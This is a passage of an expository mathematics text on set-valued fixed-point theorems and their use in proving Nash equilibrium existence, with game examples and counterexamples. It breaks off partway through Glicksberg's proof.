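Suppose two airlines play a game in which each chooses a departure time for a daily flight on a 24-hour clock. Airline 2 wants to leave at the same time as airline 1, and airline 1 wants to leave six hours after airline 2. Each has a single best response, which varies continuously with the other's choice, but no pair of times suits both. Matching pennies without mixed strategies also has no pair of choices that suits both players, because the best responses cycle through the four pairs of pure strategies, which form the corners of a square. Mixed strategies add the rest of the square, including the fixed point at its centre.

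Convexity of the domain is sufficient but not necessary. Border proves that every continuous function from a retract of a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. The result applies to the plus sign, which is not convex but is a retract of a square. Kakutani's substitution G(x) = F(ρ(x)), where ρ is the retraction onto the domain, extends the result to set-valued maps with a closed graph and nonempty convex values.

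### Upper and lower hemicontinuity

A map F is upper hemicontinuous at x if every open set that contains F(x) also contains F(x′) for all x′ close enough to x. It is lower hemicontinuous at x if every open set that meets F(x) also meets F(x′) for all x′ close enough to x. As we move away from x, an upper hemicontinuous map can suddenly lose image points but cannot suddenly gain distant ones, whereas a lower hemicontinuous map can suddenly gain points but cannot suddenly lose them.

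| Map | Upper hemicontinuous | Lower hemicontinuous | Closed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold map on [0, 1] | yes | no | yes |
| [0, 1] for x ≠ 0.7, {0} at 0.7 | no | yes | no |
| {x/2} for 0 < x ≤ 1, (0, 1] at 0 | yes | no | no |
| {1/x} for x > 0, {0} at 0, into [0, ∞) | no | no | yes |

The threshold map is not lower hemicontinuous because the open interval (0.4, 0.6) meets the image of 0.7 but no other image. The last row shows that a closed graph does not imply upper hemicontinuity when no bounded set contains all the images.

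The map on [0, 1] that sends 0 to (0, 1] and each x > 0 to {x/2} has no fixed point, since x/2 ≠ x for positive x and 0 is not in (0, 1]. It is upper hemicontinuous at 0 because any open set that contains (0, 1] contains every x/2. The domain is compact and convex, and the values are nonempty and convex, but the value at 0 is not closed. So if we state Kakutani's theorem with upper hemicontinuity in place of the closed graph, we must also require closed values.

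McLennan and Tourky use upper hemicontinuity directly in their proof. Their sequence xₘ accumulates at some x*, and each term is an average of image points taken near the previous terms closest to it. Suppose x* is not in F(x*). Since F(x*) is closed and convex, it lies in a convex open set V whose closure does not contain x*. By upper hemicontinuity, the images of all points near x* lie in V, and so do their averages. The sequence therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to x*, a contradiction.

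### Continuous selections

Lower hemicontinuous maps with closed convex values also have fixed points. A continuous selection of F is a continuous function f with f(x) ∈ F(x) for every x. If F maps a compact convex set in Euclidean space to itself and has a continuous selection f, Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point of f, which is also a fixed point of F. In 1956 Ernest Michael proved that a continuous selection exists whenever F is lower hemicontinuous and its values are nonempty, closed and convex. *Ernest Michael and Theory of Continuous Selections* (Repovš and Semenov, 2008) gives the general form, in which the domain is paracompact and the values lie in a Banach space, a complete normed vector space. All compact Hausdorff spaces and metric spaces are paracompact.

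When the domain is compact, the proof starts by fixing ε > 0 and choosing a point y in F(x) for each x. By lower hemicontinuity, F(x′) comes within ε of y for all x′ in some open set around x. Finitely many of these open sets cover the domain. Take continuous weights that sum to one, each zero outside its own set, and let f₁(x′) be the weighted average of the chosen points. This average involves only points within ε of F(x′), and F(x′) is convex, so f₁(x′) is also within ε of F(x′). Repeat the construction with smaller and smaller ε, using only the part of F(x′) near the previous function. The functions converge uniformly, and since F(x′) is closed, their limit is a continuous selection.

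Kakutani's theorem does not apply to the map that sends 0.7 to {0} and every other point to [0, 1], but this map has the continuous selection |x − 0.7|, whose fixed point is 0.35. Michael's selection theorem does not apply to the threshold map, because any selection from that map would have to drop from 1 to 0 at a single point and so could not be continuous.

Best-response maps usually behave like the threshold map. When a small change in the opponents' strategies breaks a tie, some of the tied strategies stop being optimal, so lower hemicontinuity fails. In matching pennies this happens at the equilibrium itself. Game theorists therefore seldom apply Michael's theorem to best responses. Selection arguments are better suited to the set of strategies strictly better than the current one, which varies lower hemicontinuously when payoffs are continuous. Park's *A History of the Nash Equilibrium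 Theorem in the Fixed Point Theory* (2011) lists continuous selections, fixed-point theorems for set-valued maps, and a covering lemma of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz as three methods of proving Nash's theorem.

### Values without holes

For maps with a closed graph, we can weaken the requirement of convex values to contractible values. A set X is contractible if we can shrink it continuously to one of its points without leaving it, that is, if there is a point x₀ in X and a continuous function h from [0, 1] × X to X with h(0, x) = x and h(1, x) = x₀ for every x. Every convex set is contractible. The plus sign, an example from Reny (2011), *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, is contractible but not convex. A general theorem that Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery proved in 1946 implies that if F maps a compact convex set to itself and has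 a closed graph and nonempty contractible values, then F has a fixed point.

Their theorem requires only acyclic values. A set is acyclic if its homology groups are those of a single point, which roughly means it is in one piece and has no holes of any dimension. Park notes that convex sets are contractible, contractible sets are acyclic, and acyclic sets are connected, but none of the converses holds. On an interval, connected sets are convex, so the theorem adds nothing to Kakutani's there.

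In the plane, connected values are not enough to guarantee a fixed point. Let F(x) be the set of points of the unit disc at distance exactly 1 from x. The graph is closed, and no x belongs to F(x). If x is not the centre, F(x) is an arc, which is contractible. The image of the centre is the whole boundary circle, which is connected but has a hole, and this one value is enough to prevent a fixed point. The map corresponds to a game in which player 1 wants to stand exactly one unit from player 2, and player 2 wants to stand where player 1 does.

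Kakutani's argument does not work when the values are arcs, because an average of points on an arc usually lies off it. Eilenberg and Montgomery used the homology of the graph instead. If every value is acyclic, the graph has the same homology as the domain, so F induces linear maps on the homology groups of the domain, as a continuous function does. The alternating sum of their traces is the Lefschetz number, and F has a fixed point whenever this number is not zero. On a compact convex set it is always 1. The argument fails at its first step in the disc example, because the graph and the disc have different homology. For each unit vector d, the points x for which x and x + d both lie in the disc form a convex set, so the graph shrinks to a circle of directions d, which has a hole, while the disc has none.

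The Lefschetz number can also show that a map has a fixed point when its domain is not convex. A quarter turn of the circle has no fixed points, and its Lefschetz number is 1 − 1 = 0. A reflection of the circle fixes two points, and its Lefschetz number is 1 − (−1) = 2. Tesfatsion's *Pure Strategy Nash Equilibrium Points and the Lefschetz Fixed Point Theorem* (1975) used a set-valued version to prove that pure equilibria exist in a class of games whose strategy spaces may be disconnected.

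Park gives a version of Nash's theorem with acyclic sets in place of convex ones. A pure equilibrium exists if payoffs are continuous, strategy spaces are acyclic polyhedra, and, for any fixed choice by the opponents, the set of a player's strategies that earn at least a given amount is always empty or acyclic. Game theorists don't often need this version, because mixed strategies already make best responses convex. In pure strategies, a payoff with two separate maxima, as in the distance game, has a disconnected set of best responses, which is not acyclic either. The theorem helps only when the best responses form a connected set that is not convex, and proving that such a set is acyclic is usually harder than checking quasi-concavity.

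Auctions are an important exception. In a Bayesian game each player has private information, called a type, and a pure strategy assigns an action to each type. In an auction the type may be the bidder's valuation, and the action is a bid. Suppose that bids must be whole dollars, that types are uniform on [0, 1], and that types between 0.4 and 0.6 are indifferent between bidding 1 and 2, while lower types prefer 1 and higher types prefer 2. The increasing best responses are the strategies that switch from 1 to 2 at some cut-off c between 0.4 and 0.6. They do not form a convex set, because the average of two different ones assigns a bid of 1.5 to the types between their cut-offs. But moving every cut-off continuously down to 0.4 contracts the set to the strategy with the highest bids.

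Reny uses the same contraction in general. Types below a cut-off follow any given increasing best response s, and types above it follow the largest one. The resulting strategy is still increasing, and every type still takes an optimal action. When no single type has positive probability, moving the cut-off a little changes the strategy only a little. Earlier proofs by Susan Athey and David McAdams used Kakutani's and Glicksberg's theorems, and most of their work went into showing that the sets of increasing best responses were convex. Reny's argument does not need convexity, and it covers new cases, including auctions of several units to risk-averse bidders. McAdams had found an auction of this kind with no equilibrium that is increasing in the coordinatewise order on types, and Reny proved that an equilibrium exists that is increasing in a different partial order.

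## From continuous payoffs to a pure-strategy equilibrium

We usually know a game's strategy sets and payoff functions but have no formula for its best-response map, so to use Kakutani's theorem we need conditions on the sets and payoffs that imply the theorem's hypotheses.

| Assumption about the game | Property of the best-response map |
|---|---|
| Every strategy set is nonempty, compact and convex | Nonempty, compact and convex domain |
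| Every payoff is continuous | Nonempty values and a closed graph |
| Every payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy | Convex values |

The first row holds because a product of finitely many compact convex sets is compact and convex. The other two need proofs.

### The maximum theorem

In 1959 Claude Berge published a theorem on how the solutions of an optimisation problem change with its parameters. For a player in a game, the parameters are the opponents' strategies. We need only the case in which the player's own options stay fixed.

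*Maximum theorem (fixed options).* Let S and Y be nonempty compact sets in Euclidean space, and let u be a continuous real function on S × Y. For each y in Y, let v(y) be the maximum of u(x, y) over x in S, and let M(y) be the set of points x that attain it. Then M has nonempty values and a closed graph, and v is continuous.

M(y) is nonempty because a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. For the closed graph, suppose that xₖ → x, yₖ → y and xₖ ∈ M(yₖ) for every k. Then for any z in S,

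u(xₖ, yₖ) ≥ u(z, yₖ).

Letting k → ∞ gives u(x, y) ≥ u(z, y), because u is continuous. Since z was arbitrary, x ∈ M(y).

This argument compares xₖ with the same z for every k. If the opponents' choices restricted the player's options, z might be available at y but not at yₖ, so Berge's general theorem also requires the set of options to be upper and lower hemicontinuous in the opponents' choices.

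To show that v is continuous, let yₖ → y and choose xₖ in M(yₖ). If v(yₖ) did not converge to v(y), some subsequence would stay at least a fixed positive distance from v(y). By compactness, a further subsequence of the xₖ converges to some x, which lies in M(y) because the graph is closed. Along that subsequence v(yₖ) = u(xₖ, yₖ) → u(x, y) = v(y), a contradiction.

In the distance game, player 1's maximum payoff against y is the larger of y² and (1 − y)². This maximum is continuous in y, although the best response switches from 1 to 0 at y = 1/2.

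The payoff must be jointly continuous. On the unit square, let u(x, y) = x + 4xy/(x² + y²), with u(0, 0) = 0. This function is continuous in each variable when the other is fixed. When y is small and positive, choosing x = y gives a payoff above 2, while any x well away from 0 gives little more than x, so the best responses tend to 0 as y does. At y = 0 the payoff is x, so the only best response is x = 1. The graph of the best-response map is therefore missing its limit point (0, 0) and is not closed.

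We apply the theorem to each player i, with S = Sᵢ and Y the set of the opponents' strategy profiles. Each Bᵢ therefore has nonempty values and a closed graph. Their product B does too, because a sequence of profiles converges exactly when each player's sequence of strategies converges.

### The theorem on pure equilibria

Player i's best responses are the strategies that earn at least the maximum, so quasi-concavity makes each Bᵢ(x₋ᵢ) convex. The product B(x) is then convex too, and Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point of B, which is a Nash equilibrium.

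*Theorem (Debreu, Fan, Glicksberg).* Suppose a game has finitely many players, each strategy set is a nonempty compact convex subset of Euclidean space, and each player's payoff is continuous in the whole strategy profile and quasi-concave in that player's own strategy. Then the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

*Remarks on Pseudo-continuity* (2022) attributes the result to Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg, who all published in 1952. Debreu proved it in *A social equilibrium existence theorem* as part of a more general theorem, where the other agents' actions may restrict an agent's choices. Fan and Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem gives the same conclusion for compact convex strategy sets in locally convex spaces.

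Each player's payoff needs to be quasi-concave only in that player's own strategy. In matching pennies, player 1's payoff (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is linear in p for every q, but it is not quasi-concave in (p, q) jointly, because along the diagonal p = q it equals (2p − 1)², which is 0 in the middle and 1 at both ends.

Quasi-concavity also depends only on how a player ranks outcomes. A strictly increasing transformation of a payoff leaves the best responses unchanged and preserves quasi-concavity, though it may not preserve concavity. *Remarks on Pseudo-continuity* uses such transformations to extend the theorem to certain payoffs with jumps. Each is a strictly increasing function of a continuous payoff, so the continuous game has the same equilibria.

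### Nash's note of 1950

Finite games with mixed strategies satisfy all the assumptions of the theorem. Nash's note, which Solomon Lefschetz communicated to the National Academy of Sciences in November 1949, predates the general theorem, but its proof has the same steps.

The note begins with a finite set of pure strategies for each player and a payment to each player for every combination of them. Nash then allows mixed strategies and takes expected payments as payoffs. If xⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability with which player j chooses action aⱼ, player i's payoff is

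uᵢ(x) = Σ x₁(a₁) x₂(a₂) ⋯ xₙ(aₙ) uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of actions. Nash calls such functions "polylinear". Each term contains exactly one probability from each player, which is why the payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities. As a polynomial, it is also continuous in all the probabilities together.

Nash then maps each profile to the set of profiles that counter it. The profiles form a product of simplices, so Kakutani's corollary applies.

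The note states that the set of countering profiles is convex "from the definition of countering". The set is convex because expected payoffs are linear, so a mixture of two optimal strategies is also optimal.

Nash then infers from the continuity of the payoffs that the graph is closed, which the limit argument in the maximum theorem proves. Since the graph is closed and the images are convex, Nash concludes by Kakutani's theorem that some profile counters itself.

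The note does not mention that the images must be nonempty. Apt (2011) supplies this step in *A Primer on Strategic Games*. The images are nonempty because a continuous payoff on a compact set of mixed strategies attains its maximum.

Nash's footnote crediting Gale with the simplification implies that a longer proof already existed. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, write that Nash used Kakutani's theorem first and realised later that Brouwer's was enough. The two proofs were published in that order, but given the footnote, Nash may have found them in the opposite order. Debreu (1975) described Nash's note as the first use of Kakutani's theorem on a problem of social equilibrium.

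In 1965 J. B. Rosen extended the result from mixed strategies to concave games, in which the strategy sets are convex and each payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own strategy. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) gives an example. Each strategy set is a simplex, as in Nash's theorem, but its points are divisions of a budget instead of lotteries. A division such as (0.7, 0.3) is a pure strategy, and its payoff need not be the weighted average of the payoffs from spending everything on one item.

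### A duopoly

In 1838 Augustin Cournot analysed a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and sell at a common price. Suppose that the firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂ in [0, 1], that the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, and that production costs nothing. Firm 1 earns

q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂).

For fixed q₂ this is a downward-opening parabola in q₁, so it is concave. Its derivative 1 − 2q₁ − q₂ is zero at q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2, which is firm 1's only best response. By symmetry, firm 2's best response is (1 − q₁)/2.

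At an equilibrium both equations hold, so 2q₁ + q₂ = 1 and q₁ + 2q₂ = 1. Subtracting one from the other gives q₁ = q₂, so both quantities are 1/3. The price is also 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9. If each produced 1/4 instead, the price would be 1/2 and each would earn 1/8, but this is not an equilibrium because the best response to 1/4 is 3/8, which earns 9/64.

The best-response map is a continuous function here, so Brouwer's theorem is enough to show that it has a fixed point. Repeated best responses also lead to it. If q is the opponent's quantity, then

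(1 − q)/2 − 1/3 = −(q − 1/3)/2,

so the distance from 1/3 halves at each step and changes sign. Starting from 0, the quantities are 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on. In matching pennies the same procedure cycles for ever.

This model allows a negative price when the firms together produce more than 1. Suppose instead that the price cannot fall below zero. Against q₂ = 1/2, firm 1's payoff rises to 1/16 at q₁ = 1/4, falls to zero at q₁ = 1/2, and stays there. It is still quasi-concave, because it has a single peak. But it is not concave, because its value at 1/2 is less than 1/32, the average of its values at 1/4 and 3/4.

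When q₂ = 1, firm 1 earns nothing whatever it produces, so its best responses form the whole interval [0, 1]. For q₂ < 1 the best response is still (1 − q₂)/2. The best-response map is now set-valued, so we need Kakutani's theorem to deduce directly that it has a fixed point. There are two equilibria. In one, each firm produces 1/3. In the other, each produces 1, the price is zero, and neither firm can raise it by cutting its own output.

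### Nash's map of 1951

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a new proof of the theorem for finite games directly from Brouwer's theorem and called it "a considerable improvement". The proof moves each player towards better actions instead of all the way to the best ones.

For a profile x, let gᵢₐ(x) be player i's gain from switching to the pure action a, or zero if switching would not help:

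gᵢₐ(x) = max(0, uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)).

Define a new profile T(x) by adding these gains to the probabilities and dividing by the new total:

T(x)ᵢ(a) = (xᵢ(a) + gᵢₐ(x)) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ_b(x)),

where the sum runs over player i's actions b. The gains are continuous in x and the denominator is at least 1, so T is a continuous function from the set of profiles to itself. By Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point x.

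To show that x is an equilibrium, note that uᵢ(x) is the average payoff of the actions that player i uses. Some action a with xᵢ(a) > 0 therefore earns at most uᵢ(x), and its gain is zero. Since x is a fixed point,

xᵢ(a) = xᵢ(a) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ_b(x)).

The denominator must be 1, so every gain is zero. No pure action improves on xᵢ, so no mixed strategy does either. Conversely, at an equilibrium all the gains are zero, so T leaves it unchanged.

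In matching pennies, let p = 1/2 and q = 5/8. Player 1 earns 1/4 from heads and 0 from the current mixture, so the gain is 1/4. T therefore raises the probability of heads to (1/2 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 3/5, whereas the best response is 1. At q = 1/2 neither action offers a gain, so T leaves p unchanged. Unlike a best-response function, T can be continuous, because it also depends on the player's own current strategy.

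Nash used the same map to prove that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, meaning one unchanged by every relabelling of players and actions that preserves the payoffs. Suppose two people each choose one of two cafés, and each gets 1 if they choose different cafés and 0 otherwise. In each of the two pure equilibria they choose different cafés, so swapping the players turns one equilibrium into the other. If both choose each café with probability 1/2, the equilibrium is symmetric. In any finite game, the symmetric profiles form a nonempty compact convex set. The formula for T does not depend on how we label the players or actions, so T maps this set into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, T therefore has a fixed point in the set.

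### A proof from inequalities

The Hartman–Stampacchia theorem, which is equivalent to Brouwer's, gives another proof without set-valued maps. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) applies it to the function f that lists the payoffs uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) of every player's pure actions against the profile x. This function is continuous, so there is a profile x with

f(x) · (c − x) ≤ 0 for every profile c.

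Let c differ from x only in player i's strategy, which becomes yᵢ. Then the left side equals uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x), so player i cannot gain by switching to yᵢ.

The argument extends to concave games with continuously differentiable payoffs if we let f(x) list each player's marginal payoff, the derivative of that player's payoff with respect to their own strategy. A concave function lies below its tangents, so a player who switches to yᵢ gains at most the marginal payoff times the change in strategy, and the inequality makes this product nonpositive. In the duopoly with the linear price, f(q) = (1 − 2q₁ − q₂, 1 − q₁ − 2q₂), which is zero at (1/3, 1/3).

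*The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) derives existence in a concave game from Kakutani's theorem and uses these inequalities to prove uniqueness. If x and y are both equilibria, then f(x) · (y − x) ≤ 0 and f(y) · (x − y) ≤ 0. Adding them gives

(x − y) · (f(x) − f(y)) ≥ 0.

If the left side is negative whenever x ≠ y, there is at most one equilibrium. In the duopoly, with d = x − y, the left side equals −(d₁² + d₂² + (d₁ + d₂)²), which is negative unless d = 0.

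### Subtracting the squared distance

John Geanakoplos (2003), in *Nash and Walras equilibrium via Brouwer*, replaced optimisation with "satisficing improvement". In 1974, as an undergraduate in Herbert Scarf's lectures, he first wondered whether Brouwer's theorem might be enough. He settled the question only after a 1995 conference for Scarf's 65th birthday.

For concave games, the method makes each player pay a penalty for moving away from the current strategy. Let φᵢ(x) be the strategy y in Sᵢ that maximises

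uᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ) − |y − xᵢ|².

The payoff is concave in y and the penalty makes the whole expression strictly concave, so there is exactly one maximiser, since the midpoint of two maximisers would give a higher value than either. The maximum theorem, applied with the whole profile x as the parameter, shows that φᵢ has a closed graph. A single-valued map with a closed graph into a compact set is continuous, so φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ) is continuous and Brouwer's theorem gives a profile x with φ(x) = x.

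We now show that x is an equilibrium. Suppose that player i could gain g > 0 by switching from xᵢ to some y, and let D = |y − xᵢ|. Consider moving only a fraction t of the way, to z = xᵢ + t(y − xᵢ). By concavity,

uᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ) ≥ (1 − t)uᵢ(x) + t(uᵢ(x) + g) = uᵢ(x) + tg.

The penalty for moving to z is t²D². If 0 < t ≤ 1 and t < g/D², then tg > t²D², so z gives player i a higher payoff than xᵢ even after the penalty. This contradicts φᵢ(x) = xᵢ. Conversely, every equilibrium is a fixed point of φ, because a player who cannot gain without the penalty cannot gain with it.

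In the duopoly, firm 1 maximises y(1 − y − q₂) − (y − q₁)², and the solution is

y = ½q₁ + ½ · (1 − q₂)/2,

halfway between its current quantity and its best response. In matching pennies with p = 1/2 and q = 5/8, if we measure distance by the change in p, the new p is 3/4.

Nash's map has an explicit formula but requires finitely many actions, whereas φ works for any compact convex strategy sets. Evaluating φ requires solving an optimisation problem exactly for each player, so it does not give an efficient computation, as Papadimitriou and colleagues point out. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) also builds a Brouwer function for Rosen's concave games from the players' maximisation problems. *Satisficing behavior, Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem and Nash Equilibrium* (Becker and Chakrabarti, 2005) uses continuous better-response maps for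 both finite games and games with a continuum of strategies.

The proof for φ needs concavity so that the gain from a small step exceeds the penalty: the gain is then at least proportional to t, while the penalty is proportional to t². Quasi-concavity guarantees only that moving towards a better strategy does not lower the payoff, so the gain may be smaller than the penalty. For example, suppose a single player chooses y in [0, 1] and receives y³/2. This payoff is quasi-concave and the optimum is 1, but the payoff minus the penalty, y³/2 − y², is negative for every y > 0, so a player at 0 stays there. With the concave payoff y, which ranks the strategies in the same way, a player at 0 moves to 1/2.

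The duopoly with a price floor has false fixed points too. Suppose firm 1 produces 1 and firm 2 produces 1/2, so the price is zero. Firm 1 could earn 1/16 by cutting its output to 1/4, but the penalty would be 9/16. No other reduction is worthwhile either, because firm 1 can earn at most 1/16 and any output low enough to earn something incurs a penalty of at least 1/4. Firm 2 earns nothing whatever it produces, so the penalty keeps it at 1/2. The profile (1, 1/2) is therefore a fixed point of φ but not an equilibrium.

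In the same game, φ is not even a continuous function. Against q₂ = 1/2, a firm at q₁ = (1 + √2)/4 ≈ 0.604 does equally well by staying there, where the payoff and the penalty are both zero, or by moving to about 0.427, where they are both 1/32. Every quantity in between is worse, so the set of maximisers is not convex, and neither Brouwer's theorem nor Kakutani's applies to φ. Kakutani's theorem does apply to the original best-response map, because quasi-concavity makes its values convex.

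## The infinite-dimensional theorem of Fan and Glicksberg

The strategy sets so far have all been subsets of Euclidean space. If a player can name any price between 0 and 1, a mixed strategy is a probability measure on [0, 1], and the set of these measures is infinite-dimensional. A bidding strategy that assigns a bid to every possible valuation is a function, and the set of such functions is also infinite-dimensional. Kakutani's proof does not cover these cases, because it follows the r + 1 vertices of a small simplex to their limits, where r is the dimension of the space. Fan and Glicksberg's extension covers them if the strategy set is compact and the space is locally convex. Compactness is a much stronger requirement in infinite dimensions than in Euclidean space.

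### A closed ball that is not compact

Let ℓ² be the space of sequences x = (x₁, x₂, …) for which ‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + … is finite, with ‖x − y‖ as the distance between x and y. The unit ball, the set of all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1, is closed, bounded and convex. Let eₙ be the point of the ball with 1 in position n and 0 elsewhere. Any two of these points are √2 apart, so no subsequence converges, and the ball is not compact.

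Now define a function on the ball by

f(x) = (√(1 − ‖x‖²), x₁, x₂, …).

It shifts every entry one place to the right and puts a new entry in front. Since ‖f(x)‖² = (1 − ‖x‖²) + ‖x‖² = 1, f maps the ball into itself. It is continuous because

‖f(x) − f(y)‖² = (√(1 − ‖x‖²) − √(1 − ‖y‖²))² + ‖x − y‖²,

and both terms tend to zero as y → x.

Suppose that f(x) = x. Then ‖x‖ = ‖f(x)‖ = 1, so the first entry of f(x) is 0, and x₁ = 0. Comparing the later entries gives x₂ = x₁, x₃ = x₂ and so on, so every entry of x is 0. This contradicts ‖x‖ = 1, so f has no fixed point.

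The function does have approximate fixed points. Let xⁿ have its first n entries equal to a = 1/√(n + 1) and the rest equal to 0. Then ‖xⁿ‖² = n/(n + 1), so the new first entry is also a, and f(xⁿ) has n + 1 entries equal to a. The distance between xⁿ and f(xⁿ) is a, which tends to 0 as n grows. But the points xⁿ have no convergent subsequence, because each entry tends to 0 while the norm tends to 1.

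As in the finite-dimensional examples, this gives a game without an equilibrium, in which player 1 receives −‖x − f(y)‖² and player 2 receives −‖x − y‖². Both payoffs are continuous, and each is concave in the player's own strategy, so compactness is the only hypothesis of the theorem that fails. If both players choose xⁿ, player 1 can gain 1/(n + 1) by deviating and player 2 can gain nothing.

Changing the topology can restore compactness. In the weak topology on ℓ², xⁿ converges to x if the inner product of xⁿ with every fixed z in ℓ² converges to that of x with z. The unit ball is compact in this topology, but f is no longer continuous, because eₙ and f(eₙ) = eₙ₊₁ both converge to 0, whereas f(0) = e₁. A weaker topology has more compact sets and fewer continuous functions, so a useful topology for a game must make the strategy sets compact and keep the payoffs continuous. The weak* topology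 does both for mixed strategies when the payoffs are continuous in the actions.

Another way is to restrict the players' choices, as Accardi and Boukas (2020) did in *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem for Continuous Quantum Games*. In their zero-sum games each player chooses a quantum state, a positive operator of trace one on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. The set of all states is closed, bounded and convex but not compact. Accardi and Boukas allow only states whose mean energy is at most a constant c. If the energy levels tend to infinity and each has finite multiplicity, this set is compact, because a sequence of states can no longer move to ever higher levels. Kakutani's theorem for Banach spaces then gives both players optimal strategies.

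### Locally convex spaces and nets

A topological vector space is a vector space with a topology that makes addition and multiplication by numbers continuous. We assume that it is Hausdorff, meaning that distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods, so limits are unique. Normed spaces are locally convex, since every neighbourhood of zero contains a ball, which is convex. ℓ² with the weak topology and the space of measures with the weak* topology are also locally convex.

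The space ℓ^{1/2} of sequences for which Σ √|xₖ| is finite, with distance Σ √|xₖ − yₖ|, is not locally convex. A sequence whose only nonzero entry is δ > 0 lies at distance √δ from zero. The average of n such sequences, with δ in n different positions, has n entries equal to δ/n and lies at distance n√(δ/n) = √(nδ). For any fixed δ, this distance grows without bound as n increases. A convex neighbourhood of zero contains all these averages for some δ, so no ball contains it.

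In a space without a metric, a set can have limit points that no sequence in the set converges to. One example uses the space of all functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], with pointwise convergence. Let X be the set of those functions that are nonzero at only countably many points. The limit of any convergent sequence in X is also in X, since a countable union of countable sets is countable. But a neighbourhood of the constant function 1 restricts the values at only finitely many points, so it contains members of X. The constant function 1 is therefore a limit point of X, although no sequence in X converges to it.

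A net is like a sequence, but its indices come from a directed set instead of 1, 2, 3, …. A directed set is a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a common later one. The net converges to x if, for every neighbourhood of x, all terms from some index on lie in it. In the example, we can use the finite subsets J of [0, 1], ordered by inclusion, as indices. Let x_J be 1 on J and 0 elsewhere. These functions belong to X, and the net converges to the constant function 1.

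A set is compact if and only if every net in it has a subnet that converges to a point of the set, a fact Cobzaş (2006) uses in *Fixed Point Theorems in Locally Convex Spaces*. A subnet, like a subsequence, runs through later and later indices. A closed graph is defined as before, with nets in place of sequences. Cobzaş also proves that, for maps into a compact Hausdorff space, having a closed graph is still equivalent to being upper hemicontinuous with closed values.

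### The theorem

*Fan–Glicksberg theorem.* Let S be a nonempty compact convex subset of a Hausdorff locally convex space, and let F assign to each point x of S a nonempty convex subset F(x) of S. If F has a closed graph, then some point x of S lies in F(x).

The theorem combines two earlier lines of work, one on functions and one on set-valued maps.

| Year | Author | Maps | Spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
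| 1930 | Schauder | functions | Banach |
| 1935 | Tychonoff | functions | locally convex |
| 1941 | Kakutani | set-valued | Euclidean |
| 1950 | Bohnenblust and Karlin | set-valued | Banach |
| 1952 | Fan; Glicksberg | set-valued | locally convex |

Fan and Glicksberg worked independently. Glicksberg's paper, which the journal received in April 1951, does not cite Fan. Glicksberg presents the theorem as an extension of the result by Frederic Bohnenblust and Samuel Karlin, and credits them with the proof technique.

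Compactness is close to necessary. According to *"Lion-Man" and the Fixed Point Property* (2017), every noncompact convex subset C of a metrizable locally convex space contains a closed copy R of the half-line [0, ∞). By Tietze's extension theorem, there is a retraction of C onto R. Following it with the shift t ↦ t + 1 on R gives a continuous function from C to itself without a fixed point, since any fixed point would lie in R, where the shift moves every point.

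Victor Klee obtained this partial converse of Tychonoff's theorem in 1955. *An Extension and Refinement of the Brouwer-Schauder-Tychonoff Fixed Point Theorem* (2026) states the converse for all locally convex spaces, but it is false without metrizability. The set X of functions that are nonzero at only countably many points is a counterexample. X is convex but not closed, so it is not compact, yet every continuous function f from X to itself has a fixed point. For a countable subset A of [0, 1], let X_A be the set of functions in X that vanish outside A. X_A is compact and has a countable dense subset. Since f sends each point of this subset to a function that is nonzero at only countably many points, there is a countable set A′ containing A such that f maps X_A into X_{A′}. Repeating this step and taking the union of the countable sets gives a countable set B such that f maps X_B into itself.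 X_B is compact and convex, so f has a fixed point in it by Tychonoff's theorem.

### Glicksberg's proof

The proof replaces F with a map on a finite-dimensional set, applies Kakutani's theorem, and then lets the error shrink to zero. Let V be a closed convex neighbourhood of zero that is symmetric, meaning that −v ∈ V whenever v ∈ V. Every neighbourhood of zero in a locally convex space contains such a set.

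Since S is compact, finitely many translates x₁ + V, …, xₙ + V with centres in S cover it. Let S_V be the convex hull of the centres. It is a subset of S because S is convex. It lies in a finite-dimensional subspace, where the topology is the Euclidean one, and it is compact. For x in S_V, define

F_V(x) = (F(x) + V) ∩ S_V.

This is the set of points of S_V that differ from some point of F(x) by an element of V. We enlarge F(x) before intersecting because F(x) itself may not meet S_V. We now check the hypotheses of Kakutani's theorem for F_V.

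To show that F_V(x) is nonempty, choose z in F(x). Since z ∈ S, it lies in some translate xᵢ + V, and xᵢ ∈ z + V because V is symmetric. So xᵢ belongs to F_V(x).

The values are convex because F(x) and V are convex, which makes their sum and its intersection with S_V convex. Only this step of the proof uses local convexity.

To show that F_V has a closed graph, suppose that xⱼ → x and yⱼ → y, with yⱼ ∈ F_V(xⱼ). Write yⱼ = zⱼ + vⱼ with zⱼ ∈ F(xⱼ) and vⱼ ∈ V. Since S is compact, we can pass to a subnet along which zⱼ converges to some z. Then z ∈ F(x), because F has a closed graph. Also vⱼ = yⱼ − zⱼ → y − z, which lies in V because V is closed. So y ∈ F(x) + V, and y ∈ S_V because S_V is closed.

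Kakutani's theorem gives a point x_V ∈ F_V(x_V), so there is a point z_V ∈ F(x_V) with x_V − z_V ∈ V.

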